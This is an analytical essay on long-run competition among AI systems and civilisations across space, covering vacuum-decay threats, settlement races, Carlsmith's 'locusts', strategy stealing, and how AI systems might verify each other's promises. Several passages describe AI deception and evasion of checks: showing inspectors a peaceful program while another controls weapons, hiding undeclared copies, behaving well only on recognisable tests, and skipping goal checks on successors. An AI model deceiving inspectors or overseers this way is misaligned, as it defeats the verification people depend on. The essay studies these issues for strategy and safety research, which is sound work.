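Some weapons might not need aiming. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a civilisation spread across a galaxy could still fall to a disaster that one of its members starts. The clearest example is vacuum decay. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and a high enough concentration of energy might tip it into a more stable state. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path, and nobody could see it coming or block it.

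In an essay, JordanStone guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance that physics allows vacuum decay and a 20 per cent chance that it allows strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. JordanStone writes that self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations seem certain to be possible, and gives them a 75 per cent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation.

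With enough independent actors, even a very unlikely act becomes almost certain. If a billion star systems each have a one-in-a-million chance of starting such a disaster, we should expect about a thousand to do so. For a 90 per cent chance that none does, each system's chance must be no higher than about one in ten billion. In a follow-up, JordanStone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled systems would run 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

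Defence could still beat conquest even if vacuum decay is possible. Vacuum decay gives nobody any territory and kills whoever triggers it, so a system that wants resources has no reason to cause it deliberately. JordanStone argued in the first essay that attackers would eventually win, but now thinks basic physics probably favours defenders in ordinary wars between stars. However, even if no system could conquer another, a stalemate could end if an experiment accidentally triggered vacuum decay, or if a system triggered it deliberately because it preferred an empty universe to one full of suffering.

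A system could also threaten to trigger vacuum decay. A system about to lose its last star would give up little by destroying everything, so stronger rivals might leave it alone. It could use the same threat to demand more stars, which would be especially dangerous if a rival made incompatible demands.

A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that most of these disasters either rest on shaky physics or, like the self-replicating machines, can be defended against. In a follow-up, JordanStone partly agreed about the machines, writing that they may be easy to stop unless they first grow strong in unsettled space. JordanStone put the probability that some galaxy-ending danger is real at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

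The risk depends largely on how independent the star systems are. If copies of one AI run them all, the copies may all refuse to attempt a dangerous experiment, but they may also all make the same mistake. JordanStone considers other precautions, such as putting monitors in every star system, or limiting how much energy anyone may control, which would help if triggering vacuum decay takes more energy than one star can supply. Such rules would have to be enforced across the galaxy, and rival powers in a loose balance might be unable to do that.

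### Why the first settlers may keep what they take

If defenders have the advantage, whoever settles a galaxy first can probably keep it. Millidge expects most galaxies to end up with a single owner, after short wars where two groups of settlers arrive at about the same time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to star systems. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins could keep nearly all resources indefinitely. Launching the settlers would also take relatively little energy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

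The main contest would then be over who arrives first. A new settlement is weak, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that attackers have the advantage for about the first 20 years, until the settlers have built a simple Dyson swarm. Suppose two fleets leave the Solar System together, one at 90 per cent of light speed and the other at 91 per cent. The faster fleet would reach a star 100 light years away only 1.2 years earlier, so the two might well fight over it. Its lead would exceed 20 years beyond about 1,600 light years and grow to about 30,000 years at Andromeda, giving it time to build defences before the slower fleet arrived.

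Over long distances, speed matters more than an early start. If the slower fleet leaves five years before the faster one, it reaches stars within about 400 light years first, but the faster fleet reaches those farther away first. Each side would therefore have a reason to keep putting large amounts of resources into faster ships, which could waste much of what they hoped to gain.

Secure borders in the distant future could make the period before settlement more dangerous. A system that is falling behind may never be able to take back the stars its rival settles, so its best chance is to attack while the rival's launch sites are all still in the Solar System.

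A treaty dividing the stars could remove this motive, and it might not need enforcing for long. Once both sides had settled and fortified their shares, neither would gain much by breaking it. The two sides would find it hardest to trust each other during the launches, when either could secretly send extra ships to stars it had promised to the other.

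## What competition for resources wastes, and which values it selects against

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes two harms that competition can do even without a war. One is waste, which leaves every rival worse off than it could be, so all of them have a reason to stop. The other is selection for some values over others, which gives the favoured side no such reason.

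### Who settles the frontier

Hanson's model of interstellar colonisation shows how wasteful a race for resources could become. A spacecraft called a seed lands at a star and founds a colony. The colony grows, uses the resources it gathers to build more seeds, and launches them at stars further out. Nobody can enforce property rights, so each star belongs to whoever lands first.

Suppose a new colony has enough resources to launch one seed and doubles them every ten years. The next stars worth settling are 100 light years away, and one seed in 1,000 survives the trip. After a century the colony can launch about 1,000 seeds, one of which survives on average. If it waits ten more years, it can launch about 2,000, and two survive on average.

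A 100-light-year trip at 90 per cent of light speed takes 111 years, so colonies that launch after a century advance 100 light years every 211 years. Colonies that wait ten years longer each have twice as many descendants, but they need 221 years to advance the same distance. By 10,000 light years out, they arrive 1,000 years after the others have taken the stars.

Colonies that launch as soon as they can replace themselves therefore take the frontier. Hanson proves that at a stable frontier, on average exactly one of the seeds launched from each star survives to found a colony. If two survived, some of their descendants could leave a little earlier and pull ahead without dying out. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 seeds are lost on the way, along with nearly everything the colony gathered in a century.

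Colonies would also put more resources into tougher seeds. If shielding halves the risk in every light year, the chance of surviving the trip rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 32. About 32 shielded seeds would then do as well as 1,000 plain ones, so a colony would be willing to use up to about 32 times as many resources on each shielded seed.

Hanson assumes that colonists inherit their ancestors' preferences, so in his model those who fall behind keep chasing the frontier. They take whatever supports fast growth and have no time for slow projects, such as collecting all of a star's light. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Slower colonists might come later for what remains. But if they set out from the same place and expand at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they will have reached less than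 half the volume the first wave has (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

Hanson asked whether such a wave could already have passed Earth. Astronomers had surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found none with even 1 per cent of its light blocked by surrounding structures. This observation fits a wave that left slow-burning resources alone, but it also fits a galaxy in which no civilisation has ever spread beyond its home system.

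The model needs a long race between independent colonies with varied goals, so that the fastest type has time to take over the frontier. Our universe may not allow enough time, because its expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the race to a few billion light years. If one group's seeds carried extra instructions for building something worthwhile after the race, and the extra data slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would arrive less than four days late after ten billion light years.

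Such a group would also stop burning resources sooner, because each launch would gain it less as unclaimed galaxies run out, and a colony in the last reachable galaxy would have no others to race for. A colony that valued only the race itself might still burn that galaxy's resources.

Hanson (2008) wrote in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, and beyond that they compete. Two superintelligences might coordinate more widely, and the more resources they would otherwise use up competing, the more they could save.

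### How much a race would cost

The computer engineer Wei Dai gives a simple model in the discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two rivals, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of what it owns, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burn. If A burns x and B burns y, A ends up with

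0.5 − x + x / (x + y).

A gains by burning more until an extra unit burned wins only one extra unit of the new galaxy, which happens when y / (x + y)² = 1. B's position is the same, so both burn 0.25. They split the new galaxy equally, as they could have done without burning anything, and each ends up with 0.75 instead of 1.

Both would gain from an agreement to burn less, but each would be tempted to break it. If they promised to burn only 0.01 each, A could secretly burn 0.09 and take nine tenths of the new galaxy.

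More rivals waste more. With n equal rivals, the same reasoning has each of them burn (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so together they burn

(n − 1)/n.

Two rivals competing for a galaxy waste half of it, three waste two thirds, and ten waste nine tenths. Each of the ten gives up 9 per cent of the galaxy to win 10 per cent.

These figures apply if a rival that burns twice as much as its opponent wins twice as much territory. If burning more has less effect, so that each rival's share is proportional to the amount it burns raised to the power r, with r below 1, the total waste among n rivals falls to r(n − 1)/n of the prize. With r = 0.1, a rival that burns twice as much as a single opponent wins only 52 per cent of the new galaxy. Two rivals then burn 5 per cent of the prize between them, and ten burn 9 per cent.

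Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, expects a low figure. In Greenblatt's view, a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would hardly help. The physics of fast travel supports this as far as speed is concerned:

| Share of light speed | Energy per kilogram, compared with 90% | Years to travel 100,000 light years |
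|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 111,111 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 101,010 |
| 99.9% | 17 | 100,100 |
| 99.99% | 54 | 100,010 |

On a trip of 100,000 light years, increasing speed from 90 to 99 per cent of the speed of light saves about 10,000 years, but going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent saves only 90 years and more than triples the energy needed.

Dai replied that rivals could send more ships, including warship escorts, instead of faster ones. And if the rivals could quickly convert a star's mass into energy, colonies behind the frontier might keep finding new targets within range. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also finds it unclear whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy fast enough to make such a race very wasteful.

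Carlsmith is optimistic that rivals will avoid many of these losses, because better technology may make promises easier to keep and nobody wants waste for its own sake. But even an agreement that wasted nothing might give some kinds of rivals more than others.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Carlsmith thinks that people will not be able to compete with advanced AI as workers, but that their values might still be competitive. An AI system could win resources on behalf of people who could never have won them alone, just as a parent can hire a much stronger guard to protect a child.

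This hope rests on an assumption that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sets out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Suppose one AI system wants paperclips and another wants happy people. Both can build factories, make alliances and settle stars in the same way. They need to differ only at the end, when they decide what to do with the resources.

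People who care about the present start at a disadvantage, but Christiano thinks they may lose ground only once. Suppose people and an AI system each own half of the world, and people spend half of their share on living well now. They are left with a third of what remains. If they invest it as well as the AI system does, they keep that third from then on. Dai answered that even one such loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value.

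Dai also argued that an AI system that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that pursues its own goals directly, and that the rival can exploit those mistakes. Christiano had in mind a system that serves the preferences people would have on reflection, such as gaining resources and staying in control of them. But he also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

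A more basic problem is that the argument for strategy stealing works best when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, in which both can lose. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing the button gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

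B would press the button, since pressing is worth 1.8 to it (60 per cent of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody takes a risk, but B wins everything because it cares less about what a disaster would destroy. A can't copy this strategy without becoming as indifferent as B.

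Carlsmith lists further strategies that some values rule out or make expensive:

- A system that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both.
- The most effective way to gain power may involve suffering or tyranny, which a decent system would count as a loss in itself.
- A system that protects people has to protect bodies that disease and cold can kill, while its rival may need to protect only hardware.
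- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- A system that stops to reflect may lose to one that acts at once, even if the faster one is making a mistake by its own standards.

A commenter on the talk pointed out that the last of these matters in a race to launch space probes. If a system wants to study the dangers before it launches, its rival may launch first.

### Locusts

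Carlsmith's hardest case is a system that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. Carlsmith calls such systems locusts. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, whereas a paperclip maximiser would rather not, because it could make the galaxy into paperclips.

In Dai's contest, a locust would burn the whole half-galaxy it starts with. Its rival's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new one. The rival finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary opponent and 1 under an agreement not to race. It can't persuade the locust to race more slowly, because the locust doesn't regard burned resources as a loss. It could offer the locust territory to slow down, but each such deal would leave the locust with a larger share of the universe.

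A locust could also win without a race for new territory. Suppose two systems start level. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its income on caring for people and grows by 9 per cent. After t years, the ratio between them is

(1.10 / 1.09)^t.

The faster system is about 2.5 times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a millennium.

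The system that cares for people could keep the peace throughout and still lose nearly everything. If a system's chance of winning a war equals its share of the resources, the faster system's chance rises by less than half of 1 per cent of its initial value in the first year, and more slowly after that. In Powell's model of war, rivals that discount the future by about 1 per cent a year never fight over a shift this slow.

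Physical limits might end this process early. An economy that started from humanity's present energy use and grew by 10 per cent a year would need the Sun's entire output after about 320 years, when the ratio would be about 19. From then on, the speed of travel between stars would limit growth, and a higher rate of saving would matter less. A system left with a twentieth of the resources might still do a lot of good.

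Carlsmith concedes that locusts are a hand-picked opponent, since one can imagine a rival with an advantage over almost any set of values. Whether real competition would produce such a rival matters more. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are fairly unlikely among the actors who would be negotiating. Carlsmith sees steady pressure toward such values, because a system that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and selection can accumulate many such advantages.

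Competitiveness also depends on the environment. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. A locust that excels at settling empty stars might do badly among neighbours who refuse to trade with it.

### Whether patience is enough

The system that grows by 9 per cent could instead reinvest everything, grow by 10 per cent, and care for people later. If every system did this, competition would no longer favour any of their goals over the others, and whoever held the resources at the end would decide what to do with them.

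A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible loses nothing by starting in a thousand years, but one whose goal is to prevent people who are alive today from starving has to spend resources now. Waiting is therefore much better for plans about the distant future than for people living through the competition.

The race must also end at some point for systems to enjoy their resources. If defence has the advantage between stars, they can start to do so once they have claimed and fortified their territory. If attackers have the advantage, a system that starts spending on anything else may fall behind a rival that keeps arming, so systems may never get to consume their resources.

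A patient system must also still have the same goals when the time comes. While it waits, it may replace itself with many generations of more capable successors, and checking that each one shares its goals takes time. Suppose each generation doubles a system's capability. A careful system takes 13 months per generation, including one for checks, and a careless one takes 12. After 13 years the careless system has completed 13 generations and the careful one 12, so the careless one is twice as capable.

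If each unchecked generation has a 10 per cent chance of changing its goals, the careless system has only a 25 per cent chance of keeping its original goals for those 13 years (0.9^13). A system devoted to paperclips would find this too risky, but one that would be content with any powerful successor could skip the checks. Competition might therefore favour systems that are indifferent to their successors' goals.

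Computers can store several copies of a goal and compare them to correct errors, which would prevent almost all accidental changes. A new design could still interpret the same stored goal differently. The advantage of carelessness would also shrink once few improvements were left to discover.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is a well-known statement of the pessimistic view. In it, Alexander argues that if competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those that do so outcompete the rest, until everyone has given it up and nobody is better off. Carlsmith calls the essay a classic but thinks it does not adequately distinguish wasteful races from the advantage that some values have over others. An agreement could end the waste, since everyone would gain from it, but it could not change a locust's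 values.

Alexander's conclusion holds only if competitors keep getting opportunities to trade values for power, the power they gain lasts, they cannot agree on limits, and whatever they give up is of no use in the competition. Each condition may be true of some markets and wars, but all four must stay true for a very long time.

Hendrycks, who helped originate the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, made a related argument from evolutionary theory in 2023. Boudry and Friederich summarise and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine*. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. In nature, selection tends to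 produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves mainly towards relatives or those who can return a favour. Hendrycks expects neither kind of altruism to protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are.

Boudry and Friederich answer that these conditions are only a minimum, and that it matters who does the selecting. A dog breeder can make competition fierce by letting few animals reproduce, and still get gentle dogs. AI developers also choose what to copy with some idea of what they want, and can select for obedience. They borrow improvements from competitors and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection typically works through small inherited changes. Boudry and Friederich add that market competition need not select for selfishness either, and draw comparisons with aviation and nuclear power, two other risky technologies.

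Boudry and Friederich nevertheless agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for survival. Two superintelligences that act for themselves would fit much of this description, because no human breeder would supervise them.

Even then, natural selection might have little to act on, because it needs a population, and two giant systems that rarely reproduce are hardly a population. Each system would also design its own successors, so it would choose their traits as a breeder does.

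Selection might be stronger inside each system than between systems. Suppose a superintelligence runs a million copies of itself, and one copy acquires a tendency to take computing time and make more copies like itself. If the new type doubles every day, there will be about a million of them after 20 days unless the rest of the system finds and stops them. So Hendrycks's argument requires the systems to lose control over what they reproduce, as well as variation and inheritance.

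### What competition might preserve

People evolved under harsh competition and still became capable of friendship and fairness. These traits help groups cooperate, and cooperative groups often outcompete others. Competition has not reduced life to one perfect organism either. Plankton compete for the same sunlight, yet there are a huge number of plankton species, partly because a successful species creates an opening for others that live off it or exploit its weaknesses.

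A standard calculation shows when cooperation is the better choice. Suppose two systems each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. After a betrayal, the victim never cooperates again. If the chance of another round is always w, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w) and betrayal is worth 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation is better if w is above 1/2.

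Two superintelligences in a stalemate might easily meet this condition, because they could remember every betrayal, exchange information quickly and expect to deal with each other for a very long time. But if the victim is too weak to respond, betrayal yields 5 in every round, and cooperation is never the better choice. Competition between equals may therefore keep them fair to each other without giving either a reason to be kind to people.

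Superintelligences might also cooperate without valuing cooperation. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A system that could work out the consequences of its actions might keep its promises for a million years, then break them as soon as it would gain by doing so.

Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might contain some good. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness, but nobody knows whether every such mind is. Carlsmith has less hope for pleasure and beauty, because a missile can be perfectly designed for its purpose without being beautiful. Such a world might resemble nature today, with constant variety and conflict. Carlsmith still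 wants to avoid it, because it is plausible enough that it would be very bad.

### Competition or control

If no agreement can satisfy a locust, the remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or growing strong. That could mean banning certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction, weapons, new technology and the settlement of space. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

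Whoever enforced such limits would need great foresight and would have to police every level at which selection can operate, from star systems down to the parts of a single mind. The limits might still fail. If they held, rulers with that much power could become tyrants, or protect themselves from better ideas as monopolies and guilds have done. An audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that a civilisation that had suppressed its most competitive members could lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith replied that there may well be no aliens within reach.

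Forethought considers a narrower form of control, in which every probe carries an AI system that enforces a short list of rules, including limits on racing. Forethought would oppose even this if nobody could guarantee the enforcers would stick to the list.

Despite these dangers, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. The commenter on the talk thought defence had perhaps an 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts entirely unchecked might therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. On those figures, if controls would stop the locusts completely but might turn into a tyranny that made the future worthless, they would be worth having only if the chance of tyranny was below 20 per cent. If attackers had the advantage and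 unchecked locusts would take everything, a much higher risk of tyranny would be worth accepting.

Forethought suggests it may be better to delay expansion until technology is close to its limits and the dangers are clearer. But this would work only if every rival waited, and a locust would be the least willing to.

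## How AI systems could verify each other's promises

A treaty dividing up the stars is worth little to a system that can't tell whether its rival is keeping it. Verification means checking that another party's goals, capabilities or behaviour match what it promised. In a stalemate, each side would want to know its rival's goals, which determine whether the rival would attack if it saw a chance to win, and its capabilities, which determine whether it has such a chance. Each would also look for hidden reserves, such as undeclared chips or weapons, and check that the rival was keeping to agreed limits on things like space launches. Strong evidence about one of these can make up for weak evidence about another. For example, a system that knew exactly what its rival could do would have less need to know the rival's goals.

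Governments have trouble proving their intentions because nobody can inspect a leader's mind, and the next leader may want something else. An AI system could show a rival its code, let the rival test a copy of it in thousands of staged situations, and help build monitoring equipment that both sides trust.

### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is a single round of the game described earlier, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models, uses the same payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. With no further rounds, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and get 1.

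Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. If both programs cooperate when the other's code is identical to their own and betray otherwise, each player gets 3. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would betray that player, who would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues credit two earlier writers, Howard and McAfee, with the same program.

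This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code would make the other betray it. Two superintelligences from different developers would have very different code, so each would need to recognise a cooperative rival unlike itself.

Barasz and colleagues do this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a logical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise, so nobody can exploit it as long as its logic proves only true statements. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's.

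A result called Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. If X had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The logic can prove this from the programs' code alone. By Löb's theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. So a proof of X exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

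FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by betraying that program. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but betrays the program that cooperates with everyone. A system that disarmed unconditionally would fare badly against a rival like PrudentBot, no matter how transparent the system was.

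*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of eight kinds of program, where the more successful kinds became more common. When programs could read each other's code in full, every simulated population ended up cooperating. When they had only partial information about their opponents, cooperation generally rose with the amount of information.

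### Revealing a secret safely

Unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma, real rivals have secrets about their strength, and such secrets can cause wars. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to games with such secrets.

In the main example, two countries, A and B, are dividing a territory, and only B knows whether B is weak or strong. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. A would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it attacks neither as long as it has to guess. An inspection that showed how strong B is would also show where the weak point is.

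Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, and B would win a war with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. A weak B will accept a share of 0.1, and a strong B will accept 0.5. If A offers 0.5, it avoids war and keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when B is weak, but when B is strong there is a war from which A expects only 0.3. The low offer is better for A if it thinks B is less than two-thirds likely to be strong. A strong B could prevent the war by inviting inspectors to confirm its strength. But A would then offer B only 0.5, which is no more than B expects from fighting, and A could also attack any weak point the inspectors found.

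In Di Giovanni and Clifton's model, each side submits a program that reads the other's program and then decides whether to reveal its own side's secrets and what to do next. B's program can reveal everything on condition that A's program will leave the weak point alone and give B, say, 0.6 if B is strong. A then keeps 0.4, which is also better than the 0.3 it could expect from war.

They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side, whatever its secrets, at least as much as it could expect if the others did their best to punish it. This includes peaceful divisions that waste nothing. If one side submits a different program, the others tell it nothing and punish it. The proof assumes that a side can withhold a secret but can't fake one, and that each side must follow the program it submits. All sides must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each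 possible secret is, and be able to act on a shared random signal.

The simplest programs of this kind again recognise only the exact programs they were written to recognise. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore describe a more flexible version, which simulates the other programs to check whether they would disclose their secrets and keep the deal. Two programs that simulated each other could keep doing so for ever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking. If that chance is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest possible payoff.

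The systems could also put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agreed programs decide. If one tries to send out a secret that the other side's program blocked, the box deletes its contents. Both systems would have to trust the box, so they might build it together.

### Why an inspection might fail

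A system has to show that the code it disclosed is the code that controls its behaviour, which Di Giovanni and Clifton recognise as an obstacle. A system could display a peaceful program while a different one controlled its weapons. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither had shared any code, at least when nobody chooses at random, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players betray each other.

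Hardware could help AI systems verify each other's promises. Some chips can check that they are running approved software, but the manufacturer might have hidden a back door in them. It would be safer for both sides to build a computer together, watch the agreed program being installed, and let only that computer control their weapons. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had no weapons elsewhere.

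A system may also have undeclared copies. Inspectors who read the declared program might learn nothing about them, because the system could erase all knowledge of them from that program beforehand. Inspectors can instead look for the hardware that a hidden copy would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, because secret data centres appear difficult to detect.

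Even a small error in the count could eventually matter. If inspectors lose track of 1 per cent of a system's 10 million chips, 100,000 are missing. If the hidden chips double every year while the declared ones stay at an agreed limit, the hidden ones will outnumber the declared ones in less than seven years.

A rival's goals may be harder to check than the number of chips it has. The rule FairBot follows is a few lines of code, but a neural network's goals are spread across a vast number of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

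Alternatively, one system could test a copy of the other. If the copy behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the other system would misbehave in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar situations. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if a system can't tell them from real situations. It may be hardest to fake the most important situation, in which the system could safely destroy its rival.

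Some facts about a program also take too much computation to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches proofs up to a certain length for one showing that it will betray a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and make the proven statement false. So it betrays, which makes the statement true, although no proof of it fits within the limit. A rival that could search longer proofs would find one, but two evenly matched systems might not have enough spare computing power to do so.

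### When reassurance exposes a weakness

Even if inspections worked perfectly, a system might refuse them, because information that reassures a rival may also help that rival attack. Coe and Vaynman (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019) consider this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to limiting weapons by treaty. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, since a state could let inspectors in.

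A treaty has to meet two requirements. Inspections must catch cheating often enough that it doesn't pay, and they must not teach the inspecting side so much that attacking does. Suppose A inspects B, and t is the chance that it catches B arming in secret. B gains 0.15 if it gets away with this and loses 0.1 if A catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if

0.1t ≥ 0.15(1 − t),

which means that t must be at least 0.6.

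Now suppose that A and B each hold half of the resources and have an even chance of winning a war, in which A would lose 0.1 by fighting. If what the inspectors learn raises A's chance of winning by 0.25t, A gains from attacking when t is above 0.4. No level of inspection can meet both this limit and the requirement that t be at least 0.6. If the inspectors learned half as much that was useful in war, t could be as high as 0.8, and any level from 0.6 to 0.8 would work.

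Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Other countries could never be sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could monitor through spying alone. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

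AI systems might face an extreme form of this problem. The plan of a fortress shows where to attack it, but a system's code might show how it would respond to every possible attack. A rival that had the code could run thousands of copies of the system to find the attack it handles worst. The sealed box would reduce this danger by releasing only the answers to agreed questions. Di Giovanni and Clifton also suggest that systems keep the code for their strategy separate from the code that contains their secrets. Inspections would be less dangerous for a system whose weapons could survive an attack by a rival that knew where they were.

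In a later book, Vaynman argues that political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create enough uncertainty to make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by agreeing to light monitoring, and states that had expected deception take the risk of intensive inspections. AI systems might create similar uncertainty whenever they replaced themselves with a new version.

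### Races to commit

Two systems that can verify each other's promises must still choose which deal to make. Both may find many divisions acceptable, and each would like to commit to its favourite before the other does. The game of chicken shows the danger. Two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each must decide whether to dare or swerve. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, as given in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

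| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window where B can see, B's best reply is to swerve, and A gets 5. If both throw out their wheels before either notices the other doing it, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general problem. Agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences may want to commit as early as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous.

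Let r be A's estimate of the chance that B has already committed to daring. If A commits without checking, it gets 5 if B hasn't committed and −9 if B has, so it expects 5(1 − r) − 9r. If A checks first, it swerves and gets 1 when B has committed. Suppose that both swerve and get 3 when B hasn't. A then expects r + 3(1 − r) from checking, so it does better by committing blindly if r is below 1/6. If each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already committed, both commit and crash.

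Being able to read each other's code may not help AI systems avoid conflict. If system B knows that system A always reads B's code before deciding, B can commit to standing firm and rely on A to back down, so A may prefer not to read it. Greater intelligence may not be enough either. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that even arbitrarily capable agents could make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs or reason in different ways.

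The proposed solutions may not work. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* reported a potentially fatal flaw in its own argument in April 2025, but still held that its proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Clifton suggests that systems agree on fallbacks in advance. If their first commitments clash, they try a second bargaining process, and if that fails, a third.

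### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how two sides bargain that may leave at least one better off and leaves neither worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can either send an army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1.

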